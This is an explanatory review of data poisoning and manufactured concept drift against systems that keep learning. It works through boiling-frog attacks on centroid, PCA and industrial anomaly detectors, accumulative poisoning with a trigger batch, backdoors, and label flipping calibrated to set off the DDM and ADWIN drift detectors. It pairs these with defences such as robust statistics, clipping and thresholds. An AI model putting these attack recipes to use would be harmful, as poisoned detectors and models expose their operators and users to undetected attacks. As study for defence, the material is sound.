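# Deliberately induced concept drift and data poisoning in AI systems that keep learning

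## What is a system that keeps learning, and how can it be attacked?

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples. Developers usually train it once, test it and release it, and from then on its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, stay fixed. Some systems go on changing after release. Continuous learning means any arrangement in which a deployed system goes on changing from new data, whether after every example or by regular retraining. (Continual learning sounds the same but is narrower: it is the branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns one task after another and should keep the earlier ones.)

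Developers let a system change because its surroundings change. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) recall that advocates of machine learning proposed it for spam and intrusion detection because they hoped a learning system would respond to new inputs, including hostile ones. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out that predictive models needed daily updates during the COVID-19 pandemic as confirmed data came in. Learning from new data also gives an attacker a way in, since anyone who supplies part of that data has some influence over how the system changes.

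### The update loop

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write one step of the learning loop as $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the parameters at step $t$, $z_t$ is the new example, and $f$ is the update rule. A common rule is gradient descent, $f(\theta_t, z_t) = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$, which computes the model's error $\ell$ on the new example and then moves the parameters a short distance, scaled by the step size $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the error. In practice, the system's output at one step often affects which data it receives at the next, an important link that the formula leaves out.

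A spam filter is one example of a system that keeps learning. Recipients mark some messages as junk and move others out of the junk folder, and each of these actions gives the filter a new label. The classic Bayesian filter scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. New labels change those scores, and the filter uses the updated scores to sort the next messages. If people seldom read their junk folder, they rarely correct the filter when it puts a legitimate message there, so its past decisions affect which mistakes it can still learn from.

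A network anomaly detector gets hardly any labels. It holds a statistical profile of normal traffic and raises an alert when traffic departs from it. Analysts investigate some of the alerts, and the operator periodically rebuilds the profile from recent traffic, leaving out whatever the analysts found to be hostile. Traffic that passed as normal last month therefore helps define what counts as normal next month. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar practice in industrial plants. Operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss the real attack later.

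A chatbot that learns from ratings gets its data from conversations. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choose between two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the well-rated ones more likely. People then rate the new version's answers, so earlier ratings influence which answers are rated later. Dishonest ratings are harder to identify than mislabeled spam, because a reader can usually tell whether a message was spam, but whether an answer deserved its rating is often a matter of opinion.

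### Concept drift

Here $x$ is an input (for example, the words of a message) and $y$ is its correct answer (spam or not spam). The joint distribution $p_t(x, y)$ gives the probability that a particular input and answer occur together at time $t$. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution the concept. Concept drift is a change in it over time. The joint distribution is a product, $p_t(x, y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)$, and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) accordingly lists three sources of drift: a change in how common the inputs are, a change in the right answer for a given input, or both.

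Real drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, while virtual drift is a change in $p(x)$ alone. Suppose 10% of a company's mail contains the word "invoice" and 20% of those messages are spam. If the company takes on more suppliers and the share of mail with the word rises to 30%, but the spam rate among those messages stays at 20%, the drift is virtual. If the share stays at 10% but a fraud campaign pushes the spam rate among those messages to 70%, the drift is real, and a filter that still classifies them as legitimate will be wrong about most of them.

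A program that counts words would detect the extra invoices without any labels. It would miss the fraud campaign, because the word is as common as before. More generally, Cerqueira and colleagues say that virtual drift can be detected without labels, while detecting real drift typically requires them. This is a problem for security, because labels often arrive late and an attacker may be able to supply them. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that virtual drift can also set off false alarms and force unnecessary retraining.

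Researchers use different terms for drift. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors call virtual drift "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for real drift, while others call an abrupt change a "concept shift".

Drift also differs in how it unfolds:

- Sudden drift: the distribution switches at one moment, as when a sensor in a network breaks.
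- Incremental drift: the distribution moves smoothly from one state to another, as when an ageing sensor's readings creep upwards.
- Gradual drift: the old and the new distribution coexist for a while and the new one turns up more and more often, as when a company moves its staff to new software one department at a time.

Korycki and Krawczyk express the two slow kinds of drift with a weight $\alpha_j = (j - t_1)/(t_2 - t_1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between the start $t_1$ and the end $t_2$ of the drift. Under incremental drift, example $j$ comes from the blend $(1-\alpha_j)D_0 + \alpha_j D_1$ of the old distribution $D_0$ and the new one $D_1$. Under gradual drift, a random number determines whether each example comes from $D_0$ or $D_1$, and $D_1$ becomes more likely as $\alpha_j$ grows. Taken literally, the two procedures are the same if the random number is uniform, because sampling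 from a blend means picking one of its parts at random and sampling from that. The verbal definitions distinguish the two kinds better, because in them incremental drift passes through intermediate states that belong to neither $D_0$ nor $D_1$.

Drift that nobody brought about in order to mislead the model is natural drift. Continuous learning exists to follow it.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

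In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, without changing the model's parameters. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself by adding or altering training data, labels or feedback so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

Spam filtering shows how close evasion and poisoning can be. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts evasion experiments that Lowd and Meek presented in 2005. Adding random or common words to a spam message did not help it past a simple Bayesian filter, but adding words more typical of legitimate mail did. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a poisoning attack that uses legitimate words to make the filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, which are then used in training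 as examples of spam. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail to the junk folder. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless, though the attack assumed detailed knowledge of the filter and its training data. In a system that keeps learning, the same message may get past the filter and later change its word scores when used for training.

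An attack that degrades a system's performance as a whole, like the one on SpamBayes, is an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually shows up in standard performance figures because the losses are large. A targeted attack changes the output on chosen cases and leaves most behaviour alone. Nelson and colleagues also built one of these, a focused attack that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. Such an attack would barely change average performance over thousands of messages, and Vassilev and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as especially hard to defend against.

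A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. In the earliest example that Vassilev and colleagues cite, from 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. To use a backdoor planted through data, an attacker needs access both during training, to plant the association, and during use, to present the trigger.

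### Three routes into the system

An attacker can fake a change in the world, supply wrong examples or feedback, or alter the system's parameters directly. Each route requires the attacker to control and know different things.

Manufactured drift, also called adversarial concept drift, is an apparent change in the data that an attacker produces to mislead a learning system. It is a form of data poisoning that targets how the system determines that the world has changed and that it should adapt. Many systems use a drift detector for this, a procedure that signals when the distribution seems to have shifted. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that to trigger a false signal, an attacker must inject examples that together form a believable new concept, which takes considerable knowledge of the real data and control over enough of the stream. Scattered corrupt examples require less knowledge and control,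 so an attacker can send them while still learning what the data look like. Such examples can slow or distort the system's adaptation to a real change, though Korycki and Krawczyk do not expect them to trigger a false signal.

An attacker can feed a system wrong inputs, labels or feedback without making anything appear to have changed. This requires control over some of the examples, their labels or the ratings. The crudest method, label flipping, attaches wrong labels to ordinary examples. It requires no knowledge of the model, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that it may take a large share of the data to do general damage. Attackers can use fewer poisoned examples if they optimise them, for which they need either the model and its training data or a substitute model that behaves similarly. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit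 a file to a malware-analysis service and let the service's own antivirus signatures label it.

Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows about future data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A semi-online attacker knows the whole clean stream in advance, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. A fully-online attacker knows the stream only up to the present, can insert examples only at fixed positions, and wants to raise the model's error throughout. The fully-online attacker is more realistic for a live service, while results for the semi-online attacker are closer to a worst case.

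Model poisoning alters a model's parameters, or the updates sent to them, rather than its training data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. Any participant can attempt the attack, though Vassilev and colleagues report that wrecking the shared model usually requires control of a large percentage of participants. The other common route is the supply chain, where a supplier delivers a model or component containing malicious code. The attacker needs some form of write access, and must know the model well enough to find a change that has the intended effect and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

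### Why continuous learning changes the problem

If a developer trains a model only once, an attacker has to poison it successfully before training ends. A system that keeps learning accepts new data indefinitely, so an attacker who fails loses little and can improve the next attempt. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attackers in three known incidents, which targeted Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all created their poisoned data after the initial release and relied on later updates to incorporate it.

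An attacker can also adjust the attack while the system learns. Zhang and colleagues model an attacker who knows the update rule and the starting parameters, sees each example as it arrives and may replace it with another, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The attacker does not know what data will come next, and so at every step estimates the distribution from the data so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again. In experiments on synthetic and real data, such attacks came close to the best possible attack.

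Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the attacker's total cost can rise when the attacker has to estimate the data distribution. If the estimate differs from the true distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, the total cost exceeds the optimum by at most $\gamma C_{\max}\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step and $\gamma < 1$ sets how much later steps count. The estimate improves as the attacker sees more examples. However, the bound is weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. The analysis also assumes that the clean data always come from the same distribution. Under natural drift, the attacker's estimate would become outdated too.

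These attacks take effort. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) stresses that an attacker on a live stream has to predict future model states, including the effects of the attacker's own earlier changes. It also found that even in a simple model, accuracy falls steeply once the attack passes a critical strength, so a weak attack that did little harm is a poor guide to what a slightly stronger one would do. Virus Bulletin observed in 2006 that the most effective attacks on spam filters depended on feedback such as non-delivery reports, and that a mail service could defeat them by withholding it. This helps less where the attacker can open an account on the same service and check the inbox.

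An attacker can also spread poison thinly over time, which is the hardest case for the defender. Rejecting all unfamiliar data would keep the poison out, but, as Korycki and Krawczyk note, a learner that treats every new distribution as corrupt can no longer adapt. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) formalises this problem for methods that limit each update by penalising distance from the previous parameters. If an attacker poisons a constant fraction of all tasks and shifts the data each time, there are cases in which no such method can guarantee that the model settles on a good solution, because the malicious shifts are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The theorem assumes a strong attacker who knows the current model and dataset, and it shows that such cases exist, not that every attack of this kind succeeds. Hu and Duan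 also prove that if the attacker poisons only a finite number of tasks, however long learning continues, a check that compares consecutive updates can restore the guarantee, even when each attack is very large.

Harm may appear well after the malicious material entered the system, and this delayed failure takes three forms. In accumulation, many small distortions add up until the model fails, though none would have been enough alone. In preparation followed by a triggering batch, early material leaves the model performing normally but makes it far more vulnerable to one later batch of data. In a dormant backdoor, the hidden behaviour is already present but appears only when an input contains the trigger.

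## How do small wrong inputs add up to a later failure?

A filter can catch a single grossly false example more easily than a long series of slightly wrong ones, because each of those falls within the normal variation the filter has to tolerate. In a boiling-frog attack, the attacker poisons the system in steps that are each small enough to pass as normal but together move the model steadily towards the attacker's goal.

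### Dragging a moving average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how fast such an attack can progress against one of the simplest learners. Their detector computes the mean $c$ of $n$ training points, accepts a new point within a distance $r$ of $c$, and raises an alert otherwise. If the detector guards a web server, a point might record how often each short sequence of bytes occurs in a request. The online version updates $c$ after every accepted point to follow natural drift.

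Suppose an attacker wants to send an exploit that maps to a point $A$, $3r$ from the original centre. The detector will accept $A$ once the centre is within $r$ of it, so the attacker has to move the centre by $2r$. The attacker cannot edit the stored data and can only send new points, each of which must lie within $r$ of the current centre to be accepted. The best choice is the point on the boundary that lies on the straight line from the centre to $A$. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other strategy is faster for the simpler update rules.

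How far one such point moves the centre depends on what the detector removes when it adds the point. With a fixed window, each new point $x$ replaces an old one, and the centre becomes $c' = c + (x - x_{\text{old}})/n$. The easiest rule to analyse subtracts the current mean instead of an old point, giving $c' = c + (x - c)/n$. A boundary point lies at distance $r$ from $c$, so it moves the centre by $r/n$, and $i$ such points move it by $ir/n$. With $n = 100$, the attacker needs 200 points to move the centre by $2r$.

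A true sliding window, which drops its oldest point, is weaker than that. The first points to leave are legitimate ones near the original centre, while the incoming points lie ever farther out, so each exchange moves the centre by more than $r/n$. If the old points average out at the original centre, the formula gives about 117 poison points for the same $2r$. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent. This is fair in that the shift grows roughly in proportion to the number of points under both rules, but the centre ends up moving about twice as fast with the sliding window.

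If the detector never forgets, each new point counts for less than the one before, because the mean covers more and more data. The total shift after $i$ poison points is then at most $r\ln(1 + i/n)$. To reach $2r$ with $n = 100$, the attacker needs at least $100(e^2 - 1) \approx 639$ points. The gap between the two rules widens quickly for more distant targets. A shift of $4r$ takes 400 points under the averaging rule and about 5,360 without forgetting. Nelson and Joseph had published this exponential growth in the number of points needed in 2006, and it looked reassuring. However, the same arithmetic applies to legitimate data, so a detector that never forgets also takes longer and longer to adapt to a real change.

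Kloft and Laskov tried a more selective way to forget old data, in which each new point replaces the stored point nearest to it. This preserves the variety of the old data. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points, and it moved faster in data with more dimensions. In high dimensions, this rule did worse than the plain average.

### Limiting the attacker's share

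In these calculations every new point comes from the attacker. On a busy server, most points come from ordinary users, and they pull the centre back. Let $v$ be the attacker's share of the traffic and $s$ the distance that the centre has moved so far. An attacker's point moves the centre forward by $r/n$. A legitimate point comes, on average, from the original centre and so moves it back by $s/n$. The two forces balance when $vr = (1 - v)s$, that is, at

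$$s = r\,\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same limit for the expected shift. If the attacker sends 5% of the traffic, the limit is about $0.053r$, and continuing the attack indefinitely won't move the centre any farther on average. A shift of $2r$ would take more than two thirds of the traffic. The window size doesn't affect the limit, only how quickly the centre approaches it. With $n = 100$ and a share of 5%, the centre covers 95% of the distance within about 314 arrivals, of which the attacker sends about 16.

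This is a much stronger guarantee than the one for the detector that never forgets, where a patient attacker always succeeds eventually. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its data completely, which makes the result conservative. But it also assumes that the legitimate points all come independently from one fixed distribution centred on the starting position, so there is no natural drift. The theorem therefore does not contradict Hu and Duan's impossibility result, in which the legitimate data may move too. If the normal traffic in the centroid example drifted towards $A$ on its own, the pull back to the original centre would weaken or disappear.

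The theorem also assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate point, however far the centre has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial. In the worked example, all legitimate points lie within $r$ of the original centre. Once the centre has moved by $2r$, practically all of them lie outside the new boundary, and a real detector would reject them. They would then stop pulling the centre back, so an attacker's share well below two thirds could be enough. However, the operator would also get an alert for almost every ordinary request, so the attack would be easy to notice.

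Their second theorem drops this assumption and uses the false alarms as a safeguard. The detector accepts legitimate points only if they fall within the current boundary. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of them fall outside, the operator restores a safe version and switches off learning. The expected shift then stays below

$$r\,\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $v$ at 5% and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, the bound is $0.058r$, only slightly more than before. The proof also requires the legitimate data to be symmetric around the centre. In practice, the operator has to know the false alarm rate fairly precisely. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours before letting the detector learn from it. The operator must also be able to tell which rejected requests were legitimate, because the detector cannot make that distinction.

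A shift of $0.058r$ can be enough to let a real exploit through, because some exploits are close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov took 2,950 ordinary web requests from a research institute's network and 69 attacks of 20 types, which they generated with the Metasploit penetration-testing tool and made to resemble ordinary requests in everything except the malicious content. In a detector trained on 1,000 requests, the centre had to move by $0.058r$ to $0.179r$, depending on the attack, before the detector accepted it. Solving the formula for $v$ gives a required share of 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. They also ran the poisoning for the attack that needed the largest share, an exploit against a Microsoft web server. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, consistent with the predicted 15.2%.

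The attack was far easier for an attacker with full control of the traffic. In a separate test with 250 stored requests, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of them, and none for some exploits. Supplying 5% to 15% of the traffic may be hard on a popular site but could be easy on a quiet one or at night, so a limit on the attacker's share protects the system only if it holds when traffic is lowest.

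### Poisoning from one retraining to the next

Many detectors learn in batches, so an attacker can adjust the dose between one retraining and the next. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Antidote* for a detector that monitors the links of a backbone network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which the data vary most. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal, subtracts it from the traffic pattern, and raises an alert if too much is left over.

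To hide a future flood of traffic, the attacker first sends extra junk traffic along the same route. This makes the volume on that route vary more, so at the next retraining one of the detector's main directions turns towards the route. The later flood then lies largely along a direction that the detector treats as normal. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker starts with very little junk and adds more in each retraining period. Retraining on each amount leads the detector to accept a slightly larger one, just as each boundary point in the centroid example allows the next to be placed slightly further out.

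Rubinstein and colleagues countered the attack by choosing the directions differently. Ordinary PCA maximises variance, which gives a few extreme values great weight because it squares their distances from the mean. Their detector instead uses a measure of spread based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can hardly move, and a new rule for setting the alert threshold. Poisoning severely distorted the original detector but had little effect on the new one. This protection fails if the attacker keeps up the extra traffic for most of the training period, because the extra traffic then becomes the typical value and shifts a robust estimate as much as an ordinary one.

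### Industrial detectors: a result that did not last

The centroid and PCA detectors summarise their data with simple geometry. A neural network combines many signals in ways that are harder to steer, and the first tests suggested that this protected it. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates an attack.

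Kravchik and Shabtai used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recording covers 51 sensor and actuator values over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, the intruder makes a sensor show a low water level in a full tank, so the controller keeps the inflow open and the tank overflows. Kravchik and Shabtai used the ten attacks that falsified sensor readings and that their network could model adequately.

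The simulated attacker controls one sensor, knows everything about the detector and wants it to accept a particular sequence of false readings. The operator retrains the detector only on recent data that caused no alert. The attacker therefore needs poisoned data that causes no alert itself and doesn't make the detector raise alerts on normal data after it has been retrained.

Kravchik and Shabtai built the poison in two ways. The simpler method starts from a normal signal and moves halfway towards the planned attack. If the detector raises an alert, the method takes a smaller step. If not, it adds the new signal to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there. The second method runs training backwards to calculate how each change to the poison would have altered the final parameters, then changes the poison in the direction that most helps the attack.

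Neither method got any of the ten attacks past the detector at full strength. When Kravchik and Shabtai weakened the attacks, four got through, each with at most two poison sequences. One of the four needed no poison because the detector's error on it was already below the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

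They offered several explanations. Physical laws tie the readings of a plant together, so a false water level has to agree with the measured flow. The network had few parameters, and changing them enough for the attack to go undetected also spoiled its reconstruction of normal data. Most of the attacks used values far outside anything in the training data, such as a level sensor reading of 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The detector also examined overlapping stretches of time, so each false reading had to look plausible in several of them.

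The finding did not hold in the follow-up. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) retested seven of the ten attacks with the same two methods and the same kind of autoencoder. The simpler method succeeded on all seven when the detector examined two time steps at once, and on six when it examined 30. The table gives the number of poison sequences the simpler method needed. A sequence is a whole stretch of false readings, and the search stopped after 300 attempts.

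| SWaT attack | False water level | Alert threshold | Sequences needed, 2 time steps | Sequences needed, 30 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | jumps above the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | failed |
| 31 | drops below the low mark | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | jumps above the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | jumps above the high mark | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
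| 36 | drops below the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |

The reversal is especially clear for attacks 33 and 36. In the first study, a model of four sensors blocked even weakened versions of both. In the second study, one or two poison sequences were enough to get the attacks past a model of the same four sensors.

Changes in the set-up probably explain much of the difference. The first study used the false readings as recorded, including those far outside the normal range. The second simulated the attacks by applying the same manipulations to normal data, and none changed a reading by more than the width of the normal range. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that a detector learned to accept much larger falsifications if the false values stayed within the range it was already trained on.

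The second study confirmed that the detector's settings matter. A lower alert threshold raised the number of sequences the attacker needed and made some attacks impossible, and on the SWaT data the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer stretches of time usually helped too, as the table shows. On artificial signals, the methods could eventually teach the detector to accept almost any attack, but often only with several times as much poison as there was original training data. Kravchik and colleagues consider such long campaigns impractical, because natural drift in the plant would make the earlier poison useless and an operator would have more time to notice. But the same drift also forces the operator to retrain, which gives the attacker the opportunity to poison the detector.

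Both studies used recordings, in which the plant cannot respond. In a running plant, a false reading changes what the controller does, which in turn changes other readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, therefore added a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, along with two more real-world datasets. They again demonstrated effective attacks, but stressed that poisoning is much harder when the process reacts, because the reaction can expose the poison or weaken its effect. The SWaT figures are therefore best read as what a very well-informed attacker could do to a detector working on recorded data, rather than as the odds of success in a real waterworks.

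### Preparing a model for one harmful batch

In a boiling-frog attack, the model gets a little worse with every step, so a defender who keeps testing it on the right cases could in principle detect the decline early. By contrast, *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack in which accuracy stays almost normal during a long preparation and then collapses after a single update.

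The idea follows from the formula for one step of gradient descent. With parameters $\theta$ and step size $\eta$ as before, let $S$ be the batch used for the update and $V$ a set of ordinary test examples. The gradient $\nabla L_S(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the error on $S$ rises fastest. To a first approximation, the error on the test examples after the update is

$$L_V(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_V(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_S(\theta).$$

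The product of the two gradients determines whether the update helps. In a healthy model, the gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and learning from $S$ also reduces the error on $V$. If the product is strongly negative, the same update makes the model much worse. With a step size of 0.1, a product of 2 would lower the test error by about 0.2, while a product of −20 would raise it by about 2.

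An ordinary poisoning attack takes the current parameters as given and changes only the batch $S$, which Pang and colleagues call the trigger batch. Their attack also changes the parameters beforehand, through the updates that lead up to $S$. During this accumulative phase, the attacker looks for updates that make the product as negative as possible without raising the test error by more than a small tolerance $\gamma$. Each update has to resemble a normal update on the current data, which keeps accuracy up, while pushing the parameters towards a region where the trigger batch will do the most damage. A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two aims.

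The trigger batch may contain only clean data. The damage occurs when the model learns from it, and afterwards the model is wrong about ordinary inputs, so this is not a backdoor, despite what the name suggests. The attacker needs no access to the model while it is in use.

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a common image-recognition network. After training the network on clean data for 40 passes through the training set, they compared an attacker who can alter only the images with one who can alter the updates in simulated federated learning. The table gives accuracy just before and after the trigger batch.

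| What the attacker alters | Preparation | Trigger batch | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | none | poisoned | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Images | yes | poisoned | 81.16% | 70.13% |
| Model updates | none | poisoned | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Model updates | 1,000 updates | clean | 82.09% | 27.66% |

Accuracy fell to 27.66% only when the attacker altered the updates directly, which is model poisoning. Altering only the images lowered it by about 12 points at most. That is still several times the damage from a poisoned batch without preparation, and a loss of 11 points in a single step would matter in most services, though the model would still work most of the time. For the image results in the table, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. Smaller changes, which people can hardly see, did somewhat less harm.

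On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the federated version of the attack needed only 200 preparatory updates. After the trigger batch, the network's accuracy was 22.49%, compared with about 98% otherwise. Poisoning the trigger batch as well shortened the preparation. On CIFAR-10, 200 preparatory updates and a poisoned batch lowered accuracy to 34.36%, while 500 updates and a clean batch lowered it to 41.71%.

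In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the preparation took two passes through the data, after 40 clean ones. By Pang and colleagues' count, even if the attacker poisons everything during those two passes, less than 5% of all the data the model has learned from is poisoned. Kloft and Laskov's 5%, by contrast, is the attacker's share at every moment in the centroid analysis, and the legitimate 95% keep correcting the damage. When Pang and colleagues limited the attacker to 10% of the images in each batch, the trigger batch still lowered accuracy by about 6 points, roughly half of the full effect. A defender who relies on limiting anyone's share of the data therefore has to enforce the limit within every short period, because an average over the system's life can hide a brief period of heavy poisoning.

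The attacker in these experiments also knows a great deal. The method requires the model's current parameters at every step, the incoming data and the trigger batch, so that the attacker can calculate in advance how the model will react to that batch. Participants in federated learning receive the shared model, so the first requirement is realistic there. An outsider who uploads pictures to a company's service would normally have none of this information and would have to work with a substitute model. Pang and colleagues also describe how an attacker who controls only some participants in federated learning can compensate for the honest ones by adding the difference to the malicious updates, but the attacker must know what the honest participants will send.

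One defence is gradient clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. It works well against the unprepared attack, which needs one very large update to do serious harm. Without clipping, the strongest unprepared batch reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.18%, no better than guessing, while a moderate limit held it at 72.07%. The same limit did not stop the prepared attack, which used far smaller updates. A limit a hundred times stricter did contain it, keeping accuracy at 80.98% under the settings that had otherwise reduced it to 27.66%. However, the limit also slows learning because it applies to legitimate updates too.

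Monitoring accuracy helps less than it seems to. Pang and colleagues assume that a monitor would stop the training if accuracy fell noticeably, so they designed the attack to cause no noticeable fall until the trigger batch, which breaks the model in one update. An operator can limit the damage by applying each update to a copy of the model and testing the copy before putting it into service, so that users never meet the broken version. But the attack has already prepared the version from just before the trigger batch, which the operator falls back on. That version passes the accuracy test and remains just as sensitive to the trigger. The operator has to go back to a version from before the preparation began, and can't tell from accuracy figures alone when that was.

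## How can an attacker fake a drift or hide a real one?

The attacks in the previous section corrupt what the model learns. An attacker can also target the drift detector, which determines when the model should learn. A false alarm can make the system discard a good model, and a missed alarm keeps an outdated one in use.

### How a drift detector decides

Korycki and Krawczyk explain that detectors commonly give two levels of signal. After a warning, the system starts storing recent examples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. After a drift signal, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. Whoever supplies the examples between the two signals therefore has a large influence on the new classifier.

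The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, watches the classifier's error rate. It needs the correct label of each example and works in three steps:

1. Compute the share of wrong predictions so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$, which measures how much that share would vary by chance after $i$ examples.
2. Remember the values at the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
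3. Give a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, and a drift signal when it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 examples, with an error rate of 0.10. The standard deviation is then about 0.0095, so DDM gives a warning at about 0.119 and a drift signal at about 0.128.

Now an attacker starts flipping a fraction $f$ of the new labels. With only two classes, a flipped label makes a right prediction count as wrong and a wrong one count as right. The measured error on new examples is therefore $0.10(1-f) + 0.90f = 0.10 + 0.8f$. DDM averages the error over all examples since it started, so the 1,000 clean ones dilute the effect at first. The table shows the average effect.

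| Share of new labels flipped | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% | warning after 12 examples, drift signal after 24 |
| 5.3% | drift signal after about 1,000 examples |
| 4% | drift signal after about 2,500 examples |
| 3% | warning after about 1,000 examples, but no drift signal |
| 2% | neither |

An attacker would need to flip about 3.4% of the labels to trigger a false drift signal. This calculation assumes that the attacker picks labels at random, that the true error rate stays at 10%, and that the classifier doesn't learn from the flipped labels. It also ignores chance. In a real stream, random variation would sometimes let a 3% attack trigger the signal, and a classifier that trained on the flipped labels would make more mistakes of its own.

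The speed of the attack also affects the classifier that replaces the old one. If a fast attack flips every label, the new classifier starts from the dozen mislabeled examples stored after the warning. If a slow attack flips 5.3% of labels, almost 95% of the stored labels are correct, and the system mainly loses the benefit of its older data.

Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) doesn't compare the error with a past minimum. It keeps a window of recent values, for example a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. It cuts this window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the means of the two parts. If they differ by more than a threshold for any of these cuts, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older data. As long as nothing changes, the window keeps growing. In the simplest version, the threshold for $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer values is

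$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm. With 1,000 values in each part and $\delta = 0.002$, the threshold is about 0.123. An attacker would have to flip about 15% of the newer labels to exceed it, nearly three times as many as DDM requires over the same stretch. With 10,000 values in each part, the threshold falls to about 0.042, and flipping a little over 5% is enough. (Practical versions use a tighter formula, which lowers these figures somewhat.) ADWIN's higher threshold makes a false alarm harder to provoke, but a real change of the same size also goes unnoticed for longer.

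### Isolated false examples and false concepts

In what Korycki and Krawczyk call an instance-based attack, the attacker injects scattered corrupt examples. In a concept-based attack, the attacker injects examples that form a believable false concept, in which similar inputs have the same label. A filter that looks for outliers may catch some of the scattered examples but will miss a coherent group, because its members look normal next to each other.

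In the DDM calculation, randomly flipped labels trigger a drift signal once their share is high enough, even though they have no pattern. Korycki and Krawczyk don't expect isolated examples to cause a false drift signal, which seems too optimistic for detectors that count errors. Whether the corrupted examples form a pattern matters more for what the system learns after the alarm. A false concept teaches the new classifier a rule that the attacker has chosen, while random flips push it in no particular direction.

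Korycki and Krawczyk describe an attacker who injects a false concept while the real data are stable, so that the system adapts to a change that never happened. The system loses accuracy, uses computing time on retraining and then has to recover. In their example, two competitors analyse the same data stream, and one could damage the other's accuracy when it chose.

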